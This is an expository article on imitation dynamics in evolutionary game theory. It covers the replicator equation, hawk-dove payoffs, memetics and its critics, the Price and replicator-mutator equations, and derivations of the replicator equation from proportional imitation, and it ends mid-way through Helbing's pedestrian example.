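# Imitation dynamics: how copying spreads strategies and opinions, and how it differs from learning

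## The replicator equation and the idea of strategy revision

Imitation dynamics are mathematical models of how behaviours and opinions spread when people copy one another. For example, a farmer might plant the crop that gave a neighbour a better harvest, or a commuter might switch to a colleague's route. The models track the share of a population using each option and specify how those shares change. They belong to evolutionary game theory, which biologists founded in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour and economists took up widely in the 1990s. In the original biological models, animals inherited their behaviour, and a successful behaviour spread because animals that had it left more offspring. The replicator equation, the field's central equation, comes from those models and is still the starting point for the theory of copying.

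### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which your result depends on other people's choices as well as your own. The available choices are called strategies, and the payoff is a number that measures how well a choice turned out, such as money earned, minutes saved or offspring produced. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, begins with commuters picking a road to work. The drive takes longer when more people pick the same road, regardless of who they are. Economists call this a population game because it has many anonymous players, each with little effect on the outcome.

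The population state is the list of shares x_i of the population that currently use each strategy. The shares add up to one. A strategy's mean payoff is what it earns on average in the current state. This can differ greatly from the realized payoff, which is what one person earned in one encounter. In a well-mixed population, where anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, a strategy's mean payoff is the sum of its payoffs against each strategy, weighted by that opposing strategy's share.

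A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody could earn more by being the only one to change strategy. In a large population, this means that every strategy in use earns at least as much as every other strategy, including those that nobody uses. Every population game with continuous payoffs has at least one such state, but people may not reach it. As Sandholm points out, assuming equilibrium means assuming that players understand the whole game and correctly foresee what everybody else will do. That is a strong assumption for a large group such as a city's commuters. The alternative is to model how people or animals adjust their strategies and see where that leads.

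### Hawks and doves

The standard example comes from research on why animals hold back in fights. Males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers but don't attack when an opponent exposes its flank. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked for an explanation based on benefit to the individual animal. They programmed five fighting styles, simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings, and scored the outcomes as contributions to reproductive success: 60 points for winning, minus 100 for a serious injury, and small adjustments for scratches and time saved. Hawk, which always fought all out, averaged −19.5 against another Hawk. Mouse, which fled at the first dangerous blow, averaged 19.5 against Hawk, so it could invade a population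 of Hawks.

The paper made clear that the result depended on the numbers chosen. Raising the chance that a single dangerous blow causes serious injury from 0.10 to 0.90 made striking first so advantageous that a population of Hawks could resist the other strategies.

Later work mostly uses a version with two strategies. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, write it with a prize b and a larger cost of injury c. Two hawks fight, and each earns (b − c)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and the dove retreats with nothing. Two doves split the prize. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 6, the payoffs are:

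| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a hawk | −2 | 2 |
| a dove | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the share of hawks. The mean payoff of a hawk is −2x + 2(1 − x), or 2 − 4x, and the mean payoff of a dove is 1 − x. When hawks are 20% of the population, they earn 1.2 and doves earn 0.8, so hawks do better. At 60%, hawks earn −0.4 and doves earn 0.4, so doves do better. The two payoffs are equal at x = 1/3, where everyone earns 2/3, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A population of doves is not an equilibrium because a lone hawk would earn 2 while the doves earn 1. Nor is a population of hawks, because a lone dove would earn 0 while the hawks earn −2.

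Game theorists call the equilibrium at one third "mixed". The term can mean that a third of the animals always play hawk or that every animal plays hawk a third of the time, and the algebra is the same in both cases.

### From births and deaths to shares

Maynard Smith and Price could work out which populations resist invasion, but they had no general account of how a population moves when it is somewhere else. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied one. They imagined animals that reproduce without sex, keep one strategy for life and pass it on to all their young. Write n_i for the number of animals using strategy i, and N for the total. If each type grows exponentially at its own rate r_i, then

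dn_i/dt = r_i n_i

and the total grows at the average rate r̄, where each type's rate counts in proportion to its share. The share of type i is x_i = n_i/N. Differentiating that fraction gives

dx_i/dt = x_i (r_i − r̄).

The last step is to let the game set the growth rates, so that r_i is the mean payoff of strategy i. The result is the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i × (mean payoff of i − average payoff in the population).

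The population average is in there only because of the division by N. No animal compares itself with the average, or with anything else.

Suppose a population has 200 hawks and 800 doves, so x = 0.2. If the number of hawks grows at a rate of 1.2 and the number of doves at 0.8, then after 0.01 units of time there are 202.4 hawks and 806.4 doves. There are more doves than before, but their share has fallen from 80% to about 79.94% because the number of hawks grew faster.

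Only differences in payoff affect the shares. If a drought adds the same death rate to every type, the added rate cancels out and the shares change as before. The equation therefore allows the total population to grow, shrink or stay constant. *Density games* describes the usual set-up, in which a variable death rate keeps the population size constant.

An advantage that only one type has does not drop out of the equation. Tarnita and Traulsen object that biologists apply the replicator equation too freely, because it requires that all types would breed equally fast if they never played the game. When that condition fails and population size is capped, predictions based on the payoff table alone can be wrong. Their main case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which defectors out-earn cooperators whatever the mix. Cooperators die out under the replicator equation, but they can survive alongside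 defectors if their growth rate apart from the game is high enough. This seems a fair criticism of how people use the equation, and it doesn't affect the derivation.

The equation guarantees general improvement in one special case, where each type has a fixed growth rate regardless of who else is around. The population's average growth rate then never falls. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, show that it rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates across the population, which is the simplest form of a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher. In a game, the average can fall. The average payoff in the hawk-dove population is 1 − 3x², where x is the hawks' share. Starting from a nearly hawk-free population, hawks earn more than doves until they reach their equilibrium share, but their spread lowers the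 average payoff from close to 1 to 2/3 and leaves everyone worse off.

### What the equation predicts for hawks and doves

With only two strategies, the gap between a hawk's payoff and the population average is (1 − x) times the gap between hawks and doves. The replicator equation then shrinks to one line:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

At x = 0.2 the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the hawk share is rising by 6.4 percentage points per unit of time. At x = 0.6 it is −0.192, so the share is falling. The share stops changing at x = 1/3 and returns there after a small disturbance in either direction. Close to this equilibrium, its distance from equilibrium halves in roughly one unit of time.

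The equation also has an exact solution, though not one that gives x directly:

x²(1 − x) / |1 − 3x|³ = K e^(2t),

where the starting share fixes the constant K. From this one can read off travel times. Going from 20% hawks to 30% takes about 2.4 units. Going from 1% to 20% takes 4.2, and from a hundredth of a percent to 20% takes 8.9. Rare strategies start slowly because there are so few carriers to multiply.

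If the hawk share is exactly zero, dx/dt is also zero, so the share stays at zero. A population of doves therefore never changes, even though a single hawk would earn twice what a dove earns. A population of hawks doesn't change either, nor does any other population in which everyone uses the same strategy. So the replicator equation can rest at states that are not Nash equilibria, because a better strategy can't spread if nobody uses it. These states are fragile, since a single hawk among the doves would be enough for hawks to start spreading. But the equation cannot produce that first hawk. In biology it would come from a mutation, which the modeller has to add separately.

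### People who switch

People can change strategy during their lives, so a theory of social behaviour needs a way to describe how they switch. Sandholm uses a revision protocol, a rule that says how likely a person is to switch from one strategy to another, given what that person sees. Each person can switch only when an imaginary alarm clock rings, which happens at random moments. They then decide whether to switch based on the current situation, without forecasting. The symbol ρ_ij denotes the rate at which users of strategy i switch to strategy j. This rate can depend on payoffs, how common each strategy is, both, or neither.

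Any such rule turns into a dynamic for the whole population by simple accounting. The share of strategy i grows by the people who arrive from other strategies and shrinks by the people who leave:

dx_i/dt = (sum over j of x_j ρ_ji) − x_i × (sum over j of ρ_ij).

This identity holds for any revision rule, so all assumptions about how individuals change strategies enter through the choice of ρ.

The equation describes expected change. In a real group of 50 people, the shares would fluctuate depending on who happened to revise their strategy and what they saw. In a large population these chance effects nearly cancel, so the actual path stays close to the predicted one over any fixed period. Given unlimited time, however, even a large population can drift to a state the equation would never lead to.

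As a deliberately unrealistic example, suppose doves turn into hawks at a rate of 0.05 and hawks turn into doves at a rate of 0.1, regardless of what anyone earns. When 20% of the population are hawks, the inflow is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the outflow is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the hawk share rises at a rate of 0.02 per unit of time. In general, if x is the hawk share, dx/dt = 0.05 − 0.15x, and the share settles at x = 1/3.

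This rule ignores payoffs completely, yet it leads to the same resting point as before. The rates were chosen to produce that match, but it still shows that you can infer very little about how people make decisions from finding their population at its Nash equilibrium. The path to equilibrium is more informative. If both models start with no hawks, the hawk share stays at zero under the replicator equation. Under the rule that ignores payoffs, it immediately starts rising at a rate of 0.05, because some doves switch for no visible reason. This kind of switching is called exploration, and it can introduce a strategy that nobody nearby uses.

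The accounting identity also shows why it is strange to apply the replicator equation to people. In Taylor and Jonker's derivation, nobody switches strategy. A hawk never becomes a dove, every ρ is zero, and the shares change only because some families grow faster than others. When people in a town change their habits or opinions, the number of people barely changes, and all the change in shares comes from switching. Taylor and Jonker wrote that successful strategies might spread either because individuals tend to switch to them or because fitter parents have more offspring, but they derived the equation from the offspring alone.

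Social scientists also apply the replicator equation to people. In *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, Topaz (2026) uses it to model citizens and politicians who defend democratic norms, break them or look away, and notes that nothing in the framework requires biological reproduction. That is true of the algebra, but it doesn't explain why people would behave as the equation describes. For animals, the average payoff enters the equation when each strategy's numbers are divided by the total population, so no animal has to know it. A person deciding whether to switch strategies usually doesn't know the average either, and Sandholm considers rules that depend on knowing it too demanding for most applications.

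## Ideas as replicators: what the analogy with genes claims

Habits can multiply even when the number of people stays the same, because a recipe gains a user whenever someone copies it from a neighbour. One way to apply the replicator equation to social life is therefore to track recipes instead of hawks. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed treating culture as a replicator in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he coined the word meme for a unit of culture that people copy from one another. His examples included tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots, and internet memes are a more recent special case.

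### Variation, copying and success

The argument requires that versions of an idea differ, that people who pick up a version mostly end up with that same version, and that some versions gain more new users than others because of their characteristics. When all three conditions hold, the versions that gain more users make up a growing share, and small improvements can accumulate.

Suppose ten people have just learned a short version of a joke and ten have just learned a long one. In each round, every new teller of the short version passes it to two more people, and every new teller of the long version passes it to one. After three rounds, there are 80 new tellers of the short version and 10 of the long one, so the short version's share of new tellers has risen from 50% to 89%. If one of the 80 drops another dull sentence, an even better version can start to spread. But if listeners retold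 the joke at a random length regardless of what they had heard, neither the short version's gains nor any later improvement would carry over to the next round.

Copying with variation and selection produces evolution whatever the material, a principle Dawkins later named universal Darwinism. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, treats this principle as the core of memetics, the study of memes, and regards detailed comparisons with genes as secondary. On that view, the fact that brains store jokes differently from how cells store genes doesn't count against memetics. This is right, but the three conditions still have to hold in culture, and a difference that prevents one of them from holding would be a valid objection.

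Blackmore also makes the stronger claim that memes evolve for their own benefit. This is shorthand for saying that the versions people copy most will persist, whether or not they help people. In the main rival theory, gene-culture coevolution, culture is an adaptation that on the whole serves human genes.

### Two kinds of fitness

An idea can be "fit" because it benefits the person who holds it, or because people copy it at a high rate. Beneficial ideas are often the ones that spread, since people like to copy what works, but people can also copy ideas that don't help them or fail to copy ones that would.

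Blackmore's example is the European witch hunts, in which courts executed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. Hofhuis and Boudry studied who gained from the mass trials in the German city of Trier. They found that the persecutors made no money, that the trials were slow and expensive, and that the hunts tore whole communities apart. They concluded that the beliefs behind the hunts lasted because they spread well. This could happen because a court that believes witches fly to secret gatherings has a reason to ask every suspect who else was there.

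Payoff-based models start from the benefit to the holder. Rieder (2009) points out in *Evolutionary Games and Imitation Dynamics* that people are much more likely to adopt a successful strategy by imitating someone of their own generation than by inheriting it from a parent. In Rieder's model, two people meet at random and the first may switch to the second's strategy, at a rate that rises with the gap between the two strategies' mean payoffs. If the rate is proportional to the gap, a rule called proportional imitation, the result is again the replicator equation. The switching rule, or revision protocol, converts what a strategy earns for its user into a copying rate, so the model assumes the link between the two kinds of fitness.

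Under that assumption, a belief loses ground whenever its holders do worse than the population average. It can still spread while making everyone poorer, as hawks do on the way to their equilibrium share, provided that its holders do better than the people who lack it. Witch-hunting may have spread this way. If people who objected to a trial risked becoming suspects, joining in was safer even while the whole town suffered. But if the persecutors did worse than the objectors, a payoff model can't explain the hunts. A modeller could make the model fit by redefining payoff as whatever makes people copy an idea. Then "ideas with higher payoffs spread" would be true by definition, and nobody could test it by measuring incomes or harvests.

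Harmful ideas may also be a poor guide to culture in general. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on whether memetics is a science, Aunger points out that culture has been overwhelmingly good for human beings, apart from the odd trait. When an idea is useful, it is very hard to tell whether it spreads because people want it or because its features make it likely to be copied. Both explanations predict that a better compass design will spread.

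### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

A tradition can stay the same for generations without anyone copying it faithfully. The anthropologist Sperber (2000) based the best-known case against memetics on this point in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*. In his example, people copy a drawing in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. A random scribble degenerates along the chain, but a slightly wonky five-pointed star drifts towards a regular star, because people recognise a star and draw the one they already know. Each star resembles the one before and was partly caused by it, but the likeness comes largely from people's existing knowledge of stars. Sperber concludes that a stable tradition itself needs explaining, so it can't serve as evidence that people copy accurately.

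Aunger sets out the test behind this objection. The original must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble it, and the information that makes them alike must come from the original. A photocopy meets all three conditions even though nobody has to read it, but contagious laughter fails the third because people already know how to laugh. People can also be alike because they share genes, learned separately from similar surroundings, or live among tools and buildings left by earlier generations. A modeller who finds a whole village doing the same thing therefore can't assume the villagers copied it from one another.

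Dawkins drew the opposite conclusion from the star. Once people recognise a familiar shape, slips of the pen stop accumulating, so the shape passes along a chain more reliably. Boudry's further reply, which Blackmore adopts, distinguishes signals that only set off something the receiver already had from those that the receiver combines with existing knowledge to work out something new. Boudry counts the second kind as replication. For example, someone reading a news report already knows the words but not the news. The reply seems to work well for news, recipes and stories, but less well for the star, which most people could have drawn without seeing the previous drawing.

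The two camps have moved closer without agreeing. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, say the dispute is about how far transmission preserves ideas and how far it transforms them, and think that much of it comes from misunderstanding. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, insists that the difference is real. He argues that culture travels mainly through means such as argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, and that faithful copying may not be the purpose of any of these.

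### When rebuilding helps the replicator equation

If people rebuild ideas, their versions may converge. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a child learning the word "red". Adults point to many different reds, but the human visual system makes one region of the spectrum stand out, and children settle on roughly that region whatever samples they saw. The paper calls the types on which people converge "attractors".

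Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accept that attractors may be strong and argue that this makes the replicator equation more accurate. In their model, a view is a number between 0 and 1. Among Illinois landowners, for example, 0 could stand for splitting the crop equally with the tenant farmer and 1 for taking two-thirds of it. The overwhelming majority of real contracts there use one of these two splits. Learners who observe a view below a dividing line infer one closer to 0, and those who observe a view above it infer one closer to 1. In a simulation of 200 people, the line was at 0.6 and each act of learning halved the distance to the attractor. Learners were also 5% more likely to learn from a person at 1 than from a person at 0.

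Within a few rounds nearly everyone was close to 0 or 1. After that only the share at 1 changed, and it followed the discrete-time replicator equation. The odds of being at 1 grew by 5% a round, so a share of 40% would need about 53 rounds to reach 90%. The strong attractors reduced the range of views to two, and the weak preference for certain models then determined which one spread.

This result assumes that learning never carries anyone across the dividing line, so the attractors can't move people from one camp to the other. Claidière and colleagues describe a case in which they do. English speakers borrowed the Latin word "data", and some of those who hear "dar-ta" say "day-ta" because it fits English better, while the reverse is rare. In the paper's invented example, each "dar-ta" leads to five more of the same and four of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to five of the same and only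 0.1 of "dar-ta". Both forms produce their own kind at the same rate, yet "day-ta" goes from one use in a thousand to 86% of uses. The replicator equation applies only if each form gives rise almost entirely to its own kind. That has to be checked for each idea, and sharecropping contracts may well behave differently from pronunciation.

### Accurate populations of inaccurate people

Copying error seems an even more basic problem. Suppose there are two beliefs, A and B, and learners mistake one for the other 20% of the time. If each learner copies one person, a population that all believes A falls to 80% A in the next generation, then to 68%, then to 61%, and keeps moving toward an even split, so no tradition could last long.

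Henrich and Boyd now have each learner observe ten people and adopt the belief that seems most common among them. Learners misread individuals as often as before, but a learner has to misread several people to get the majority wrong, so only about 2% of learners in the all-A population end up with B. The population therefore preserves its beliefs accurately even though individual learners copy inaccurately. A population that starts with A stays close to all-A, and one that starts with B stays close to all-B, even in the same environment.

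The pull towards the majority also works against a good new idea while it is rare. Henrich and Boyd grant that only fairly strong selection can produce improvement under these conditions. They expect selection on culture to be strong enough, since innovations spread over decades rather than millennia.

### The blending problem

Many cultural traits also seem to blend. A person's accent, or idea of a fair tip, may fall somewhere between those of several other people. Blending in animals was a problem for Darwin too. Rieder recounts that he didn't know Mendel's genetics, and that his theory met resistance because variation seemed bound to shrink with each generation.

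Suppose people's opinions about the right tip have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In each round, they pair off at random and both adopt the midpoint of their opinions. The midpoint of two unrelated values has half the variance of a single value, so the variance halves each round. After ten rounds, the variance is about 0.1% of what it was and the standard deviation is 0.16 points, which leaves almost no variation for selection to act on.

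Now suppose that each of 100 people copies the whole view of one randomly chosen person from the previous round. The probability that any two people copied the same person is 1/100. If they did, they agree exactly. Otherwise they differ, on average, as much as two people did in the previous round. The expected variance therefore falls by 1% a round, and about 90% of it (0.99¹⁰) is left after ten rounds.

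So full averaging would soon stop selection if nothing replaced the lost variation. But people who average also make mistakes. If everyone misses the midpoint by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance settles at 2, where the errors add as much as the averaging removes. That is a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which leaves selection something to act on. The less exact the learning, the less damage the blending does. (Averaging models of opinion usually have people move only part of the way towards each other, which slows the loss.)

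Henrich and Boyd also put error to work in a model that contains no exact copies at all. Everyone tries to copy the best arrow maker in the group. The most likely result falls short of the master's skill by an amount α, but results vary with a spread β, and occasionally a learner gets lucky and does better than the master. In the next round everyone copies that person. With N learners, average skill changes in each round by

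−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

If α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 50 loses about half a point per round and a group of 200 gains almost 0.9. The break-even size is about 83. Henrich used the same reasoning to explain why Tasmanians lost technology after their population shrank. The model rests on the generous assumption that everyone can identify the best arrow maker and learn from that person. Still, it is enough to refute the claim that culture can improve only if people faithfully copy discrete units.

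### Selection and transformation

To find out how much of a cultural change comes from people's choice of models, and how much from what learners do to the material, one can use an equation that George Price published in 1970. Give each person a number z for the trait in question, and let w be the number of learners that person influences. Then

(average w) × (change in average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

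The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when people with a high z attract more learners. The second term measures transformation. In it, Δz is the difference in z between the learners and the person they learned from, and E is the average over the people who served as models.

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) applies the Price equation to singing. In a simplified version, one teacher sings songs with a complexity of 10 and has three pupils, while another sings songs with a complexity of 6 and has one pupil. Every pupil forgets some details and ends up 2 points below the teacher. The teachers average 8 and the pupils average 7. The covariance between complexity and number of pupils is 2, and the transformation term is −4. Dividing both by the average of two pupils per teacher gives a gain of 1 from selection and a loss of 2 from forgetting,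 so songs get simpler even though pupils prefer the more complex singer.

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations under three sets of assumptions. In the first, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose singers at random and forgot a little. In the third, singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but forgetting outweighed the preference. Average complexity fell in almost the same way in all three. Someone who saw only the trend could not tell whether selection had caused it, opposed it or played no part.

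Biologists can usually infer selection from good design, because errors in copying DNA aren't biased towards better design. When people copy songs or tools, their errors and alterations often make the songs easier to sing or the tools easier to hold. I think this is a more serious problem for memetics than the long argument over whether culture comes in units, because memeticists explain well-designed ideas by selection.

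The replicator equation is the special case in which the transformation term is zero. If z is 1 for people who use strategy i and 0 for everyone else, the average of z is the share x_i, and the covariance is x_i times the gap between the copying rate of strategy i and the average copying rate. Replacing copying rates with payoffs gives the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Anyone who applies that equation to people therefore assumes that those who copy a hawk become hawks, or at least that copying errors cancel out.

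### What misreading adds

The Price equation divides up a change that has already happened, so it can't forecast the next one. For that, a modeller has to specify the errors. *Deriving the replicator mutator dynamic from conditional imitation*, a short derivation under that title, does so with a simple revision protocol. A randomly chosen learner looks at a randomly chosen person, who uses strategy j. The learner decides to imitate with probability f_j, which is the payoff of strategy j on a scale from 0 to 1. But the learner sees only behaviour and has to infer the strategy behind it, and arrives at strategy i with probability Q_ji. The expected change is

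dx_i/dt = (sum over j of x_j f_j Q_ji) − x_i × (average payoff in the population).

This is the replicator-mutator equation. If nobody ever misreads anyone, the sum shrinks to x_i f_i and the replicator equation returns.

Suppose strategy A always earns 0.8 and strategy B always earns 0.4. Without errors, A takes over from any starting share above zero. If learners misread each strategy as the other 10% of the time, A's share settles at about 82%. Errors also introduce A into a population where everyone uses B. Some learners mistake B for A, so A's share immediately starts rising at a rate of 0.04. Without these errors, A could appear there only through exploration or mutation.

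Copying errors that favor one variant can reverse the outcome. If A earns twice as much as B, and learners sometimes mistake A for B but never B for A, A's share settles at 1 − 2u, where u is the chance of mistaking A for B. A disappears once u reaches one half.

The "data" example has the same structure. Each use of the Latin pronunciation, "dar-ta", leads to nine further uses of the word, while each use of the English "day-ta" leads to only 5.1, so by this count selection favours "dar-ta". It still loses to "day-ta" because speakers pronounce four of every nine of those further uses the English way.

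### What the mathematics needs from memetics

The three equations need different parts of the memetic premise:

| Claim | Replicator equation | Replicator-mutator equation | Price equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas come in distinct types | needed | needed | not needed |
| Learners end up with the type they copied | needed, at least on balance | not needed if the error rates are known | not needed |
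| People copy some types more than others | needed for any change | not needed, since errors alone can shift shares | not needed |
| Ideas evolve for their own benefit | not needed | not needed | not needed |

The first two requirements are weaker than they look, because attractors can sort a continuous range of views into types, and conformity can make copying accurate across a population even when individuals copy inaccurately. Memeticists have also argued over whether a meme is a pattern in the brain, a piece of behaviour or an object. The equations only count users, so they work with any of these answers. It also doesn't matter that people often invent new ideas on purpose, whereas genetic mutations are blind. Blackmore argues that selection doesn't require blind variation, and none of the three equations has a term for how a new type arises.

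According to memetics, some ideas gain more users than others, but the theory has no general rule for predicting which ones or by how much. A payoff-based model has to supply that rule by specifying what people can see of one another's success and how they respond to it.

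## How copying successful people leads to the replicator equation

People in Rieder's model compare mean payoffs, but someone who wants to copy success usually can't observe these. A farmer can see which crop a neighbour planted and how this year's harvest turned out, but not what that crop earns on average across the district. A large population still follows the replicator equation if each person compares one of their own results with one of somebody else's and copies that person, if they earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

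### A proof for two strategies

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof for two strategies, A and B, in a well-mixed population. Everyone plays the game once against a random opponent and earns a realized payoff. Then one randomly chosen person observes another. If the observed person earned more, the observer adopts that person's strategy with probability

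(observed person's payoff − observer's payoff) / D,

where D is the largest gap that can occur between a user of A and a user of B. Dividing by D keeps the probability from exceeding 1. If the observed person earned the same or less, the observer changes nothing. This is proportional imitation based on realized payoffs. A population of M people makes M such observations per unit of time, so each person gets one chance to revise per unit on average.

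Observers can switch strategies only when they see someone using the other one. If a share x of the population uses A and the rest use B, the chance that a random observation is of an A user by a B user is (1 − x)x, and the chance of the reverse is x(1 − x). These are equal, so opportunities to switch from B to A are as common as opportunities to switch from A to B. This holds even when one strategy is rare, because the small number of users limits both how often others see it and how many people can switch away from it.

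Suppose the A user earned a and the B user earned b. If a is larger, a B user who observes the A user switches with probability (a − b)/D, while an A user who observes the B user does not switch. If b is larger, only the A user switches, with probability (b − a)/D. A's expected gain minus its expected loss is therefore (a − b)/D in the first case and −(b − a)/D in the second, which are equal.

The whole proof rests on this cancellation. The inflow alone depends on how often a exceeds b and by how much, so knowing the mean payoffs isn't enough to calculate it. But inflow minus outflow leaves the plain difference a − b, whether positive or negative, and the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Over many encounters, a averages out to the mean payoff of A and b to the mean payoff of B:

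dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (mean payoff of A − mean payoff of B) / D.

This is the two-strategy form of the replicator equation divided by D, and the division changes only the speed.

The same reasoning works for any number of strategies. Strategy i makes a net gain of x_i x_j × (mean payoff of i − mean payoff of j)/D from each other strategy j. Summing over all j gives x_i × (mean payoff of i − average payoff in the population)/D. The population average appears because the observed person is a random member of the population, and nobody has to know that average.

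Fontanari calls the proof non-rigorous. It treats probabilities as equal to shares, which is exact only for an infinite population. The proof also covers games that people play in groups, where a payoff depends on how many members use each strategy.

### Hawks and doves who copy each other

In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 6, D is 3. That is the gap between the −2 of a hawk that met a hawk and the 1 of a dove that met a dove. Suppose 20% of the population are hawks. When a hawk and a dove compare results, four pairs of payoffs are possible:

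| Hawk earned | Dove earned | Probability of this pair | Who would copy | Probability of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.16 | the dove | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | the dove | 1/3 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.04 | the hawk | 2/3 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.16 | the hawk | 1 |

A dove that observes a hawk therefore switches with probability 0.16 × 2/3 + 0.64 × 1/3 = 0.32. A hawk that observes a dove switches with probability 0.04 × 2/3 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.187. The difference is 0.133, the gap between the mean payoffs (1.2 and 0.8) divided by 3. Multiplying by x(1 − x) = 0.16 gives dx/dt = 0.0213, one third of the 0.064 in the original replicator equation. Going from 20% hawks to 30% now takes about 7.2 units of time instead of 2.4, so each member of the population observes another about seven times in that period.

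In a population of 1,000, about 160 doves observe a hawk in one unit of time, and 51 of them switch. About 160 hawks observe a dove, and 30 of them switch. Those 30 give up the strategy that earns more on average because they happened to meet another hawk. The 81 switches produce a net gain of only 21 hawks.

At equilibrium, when a third of the population are hawks, the two switching probabilities are both 8/27, or about 0.30, so individuals keep switching strategies while the shares stay constant.

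The person a player observes should not be their own opponent. Fontanari stresses that the observer's payoff and the observed player's payoff almost never come from the same game, and the proof would fail if they did. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk always gets 2 and the dove always gets 0. If players copied their opponents, doves that met hawks would switch two times out of three and hawks would never switch back, so the whole population would end up as hawks earning −2.

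The cancellation also requires the probability of copying to be proportional to the payoff gap. Under copy-if-better, the rule in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019), only the ranking of the two payoffs matters, so inflow minus outflow no longer averages out to the difference between the mean payoffs. It doesn't average out to that difference under the S-shaped Fermi rule either.

### Earlier routes to the result

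Fontanari's proof is recent, but the result dates from the 1990s. Helbing, a physicist, published the rule in 1992 and set out its consequences in later papers. In *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, he treats a meeting between two people much like a collision between two gas molecules, with a rate for each possible outcome.

When a user of strategy y meets a user of strategy x, the y user may switch to x. The rate of switching is proportional to how much higher x's mean payoff is, and is zero if it is not higher. From this rule, one can derive how the probability of every possible make-up of the population changes over time, and show that the average make-up approximately follows the replicator equation.

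Helbing's *A stochastic behavioral model and a ‘microscopic’ foundation of evolutionary game theory* assumes that people know more than they do in Fontanari's model. They know from experience roughly what their own strategy earns on average, and two people with common interests tell each other. Helbing assumes no copying between groups with conflicting interests, because people there would keep their experiences to themselves. People in this model therefore learn about other strategies more by talking openly than by watching others.

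When individuals compare mean payoffs, a hawk earning 1.2 never copies a dove earning 0.8. If the copying probability is again the payoff gap divided by 3, 21 of the 160 doves that observe a hawk switch, which gives hawks the same net gain as before. Telling the two versions apart requires following individuals, because the shares change by the same amount in both.

Björnerstedt and Weibull (1994) model imitation differently in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, a working paper that appeared as a book chapter in 1996. As the economist Karl Schlag describes their model, people again know mean payoffs, but they switch mainly because they are dissatisfied. The less they earn, the more often they reconsider, and when they do, they copy whomever they see.

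The replicator equation can arise even when nobody knows what other people earned. Let h be the highest possible payoff and R the difference between the highest and lowest. A B user who earned b switches to A with probability (h − b)/R on seeing an A user, and an A user who earned a switches to B with probability (h − a)/R on seeing a B user. The difference between these probabilities is (a − b)/R, so the net movement toward A is proportional to its payoff advantage, as before. Under this rule, people quite often copy someone who earned less than they did.

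In 2005, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert started with a model of a finite population and let its size grow without limit. According to Fontanari, people in their model play against everyone else before comparing average payoffs. Each person has a baseline probability of copying, which the payoff gap raises or lowers slightly. Baseline copying happens equally in both directions and cancels out, so only the payoff gap produces a net change in how common each strategy is.

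Fontanari considers both assumptions unnecessary, and his proof shows that they are. He also shows that it can matter whether people compare mean or realized payoffs. In a majority-vote game for groups, everyone has the same mean payoff, but realized payoffs differ. If people copied in proportion to gaps in mean payoff, the population would never change. If they compare realized payoffs, a finite population keeps changing by chance.

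### When the average equation fails

All these derivations give expected change, and Helbing warned that the replicator equation can be wrong even about the average, because the speed of change is not a linear function of the shares. For example, under proportional imitation the hawk share rises at 0.021 in a town with 10% hawks and at 0.007 in a town with 30%, an average of 0.014. Putting the average share of 20% into the equation gives 0.0213, which is about 50% higher.

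To correct this, Helbing adds a term for the spread. With two strategies it reads

average rate ≈ rate at the average share + ½ × variance × curvature,

where the curvature is the second derivative of the rate. For the two towns the variance is 0.01 and the curvature at 20% is −1.47, so the correction is −0.0073 and brings the answer back to 0.014. With more strategies, the correction also includes the covariances between the numbers of people who use each one. A second set of equations describes how the variances and covariances grow, and one has to solve both sets together.

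Helbing's numerical work suggests a rule of thumb based on the relative variance, which is the variance in a strategy's number of users divided by the square of the mean number. The uncorrected equation starts to become inaccurate when the relative variance exceeds 0.04 for any strategy, and the corrected one is reliable up to about 0.12. These limits correspond to standard deviations of 20% and about 35% of the mean. If each of 50 people were independently a hawk with probability 0.2, the relative variance for hawks would be 0.08, which is above the first limit. For 1,000 people it would be 0.004. These limits come from a single example, and other games may have different ones.

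The example concerns pedestrians who have to pass each other on the left or on the right. Either side will do, provided both people choose the same one. People copy the more successful side, and they also switch sides spontaneously at a rate W, which is exploration. Let p be the share who keep right, and choose units in which the copying rate times the benefit of matching equals 1. Then

dp/dt = −2(p − ½) × [W − p(1 − p)].

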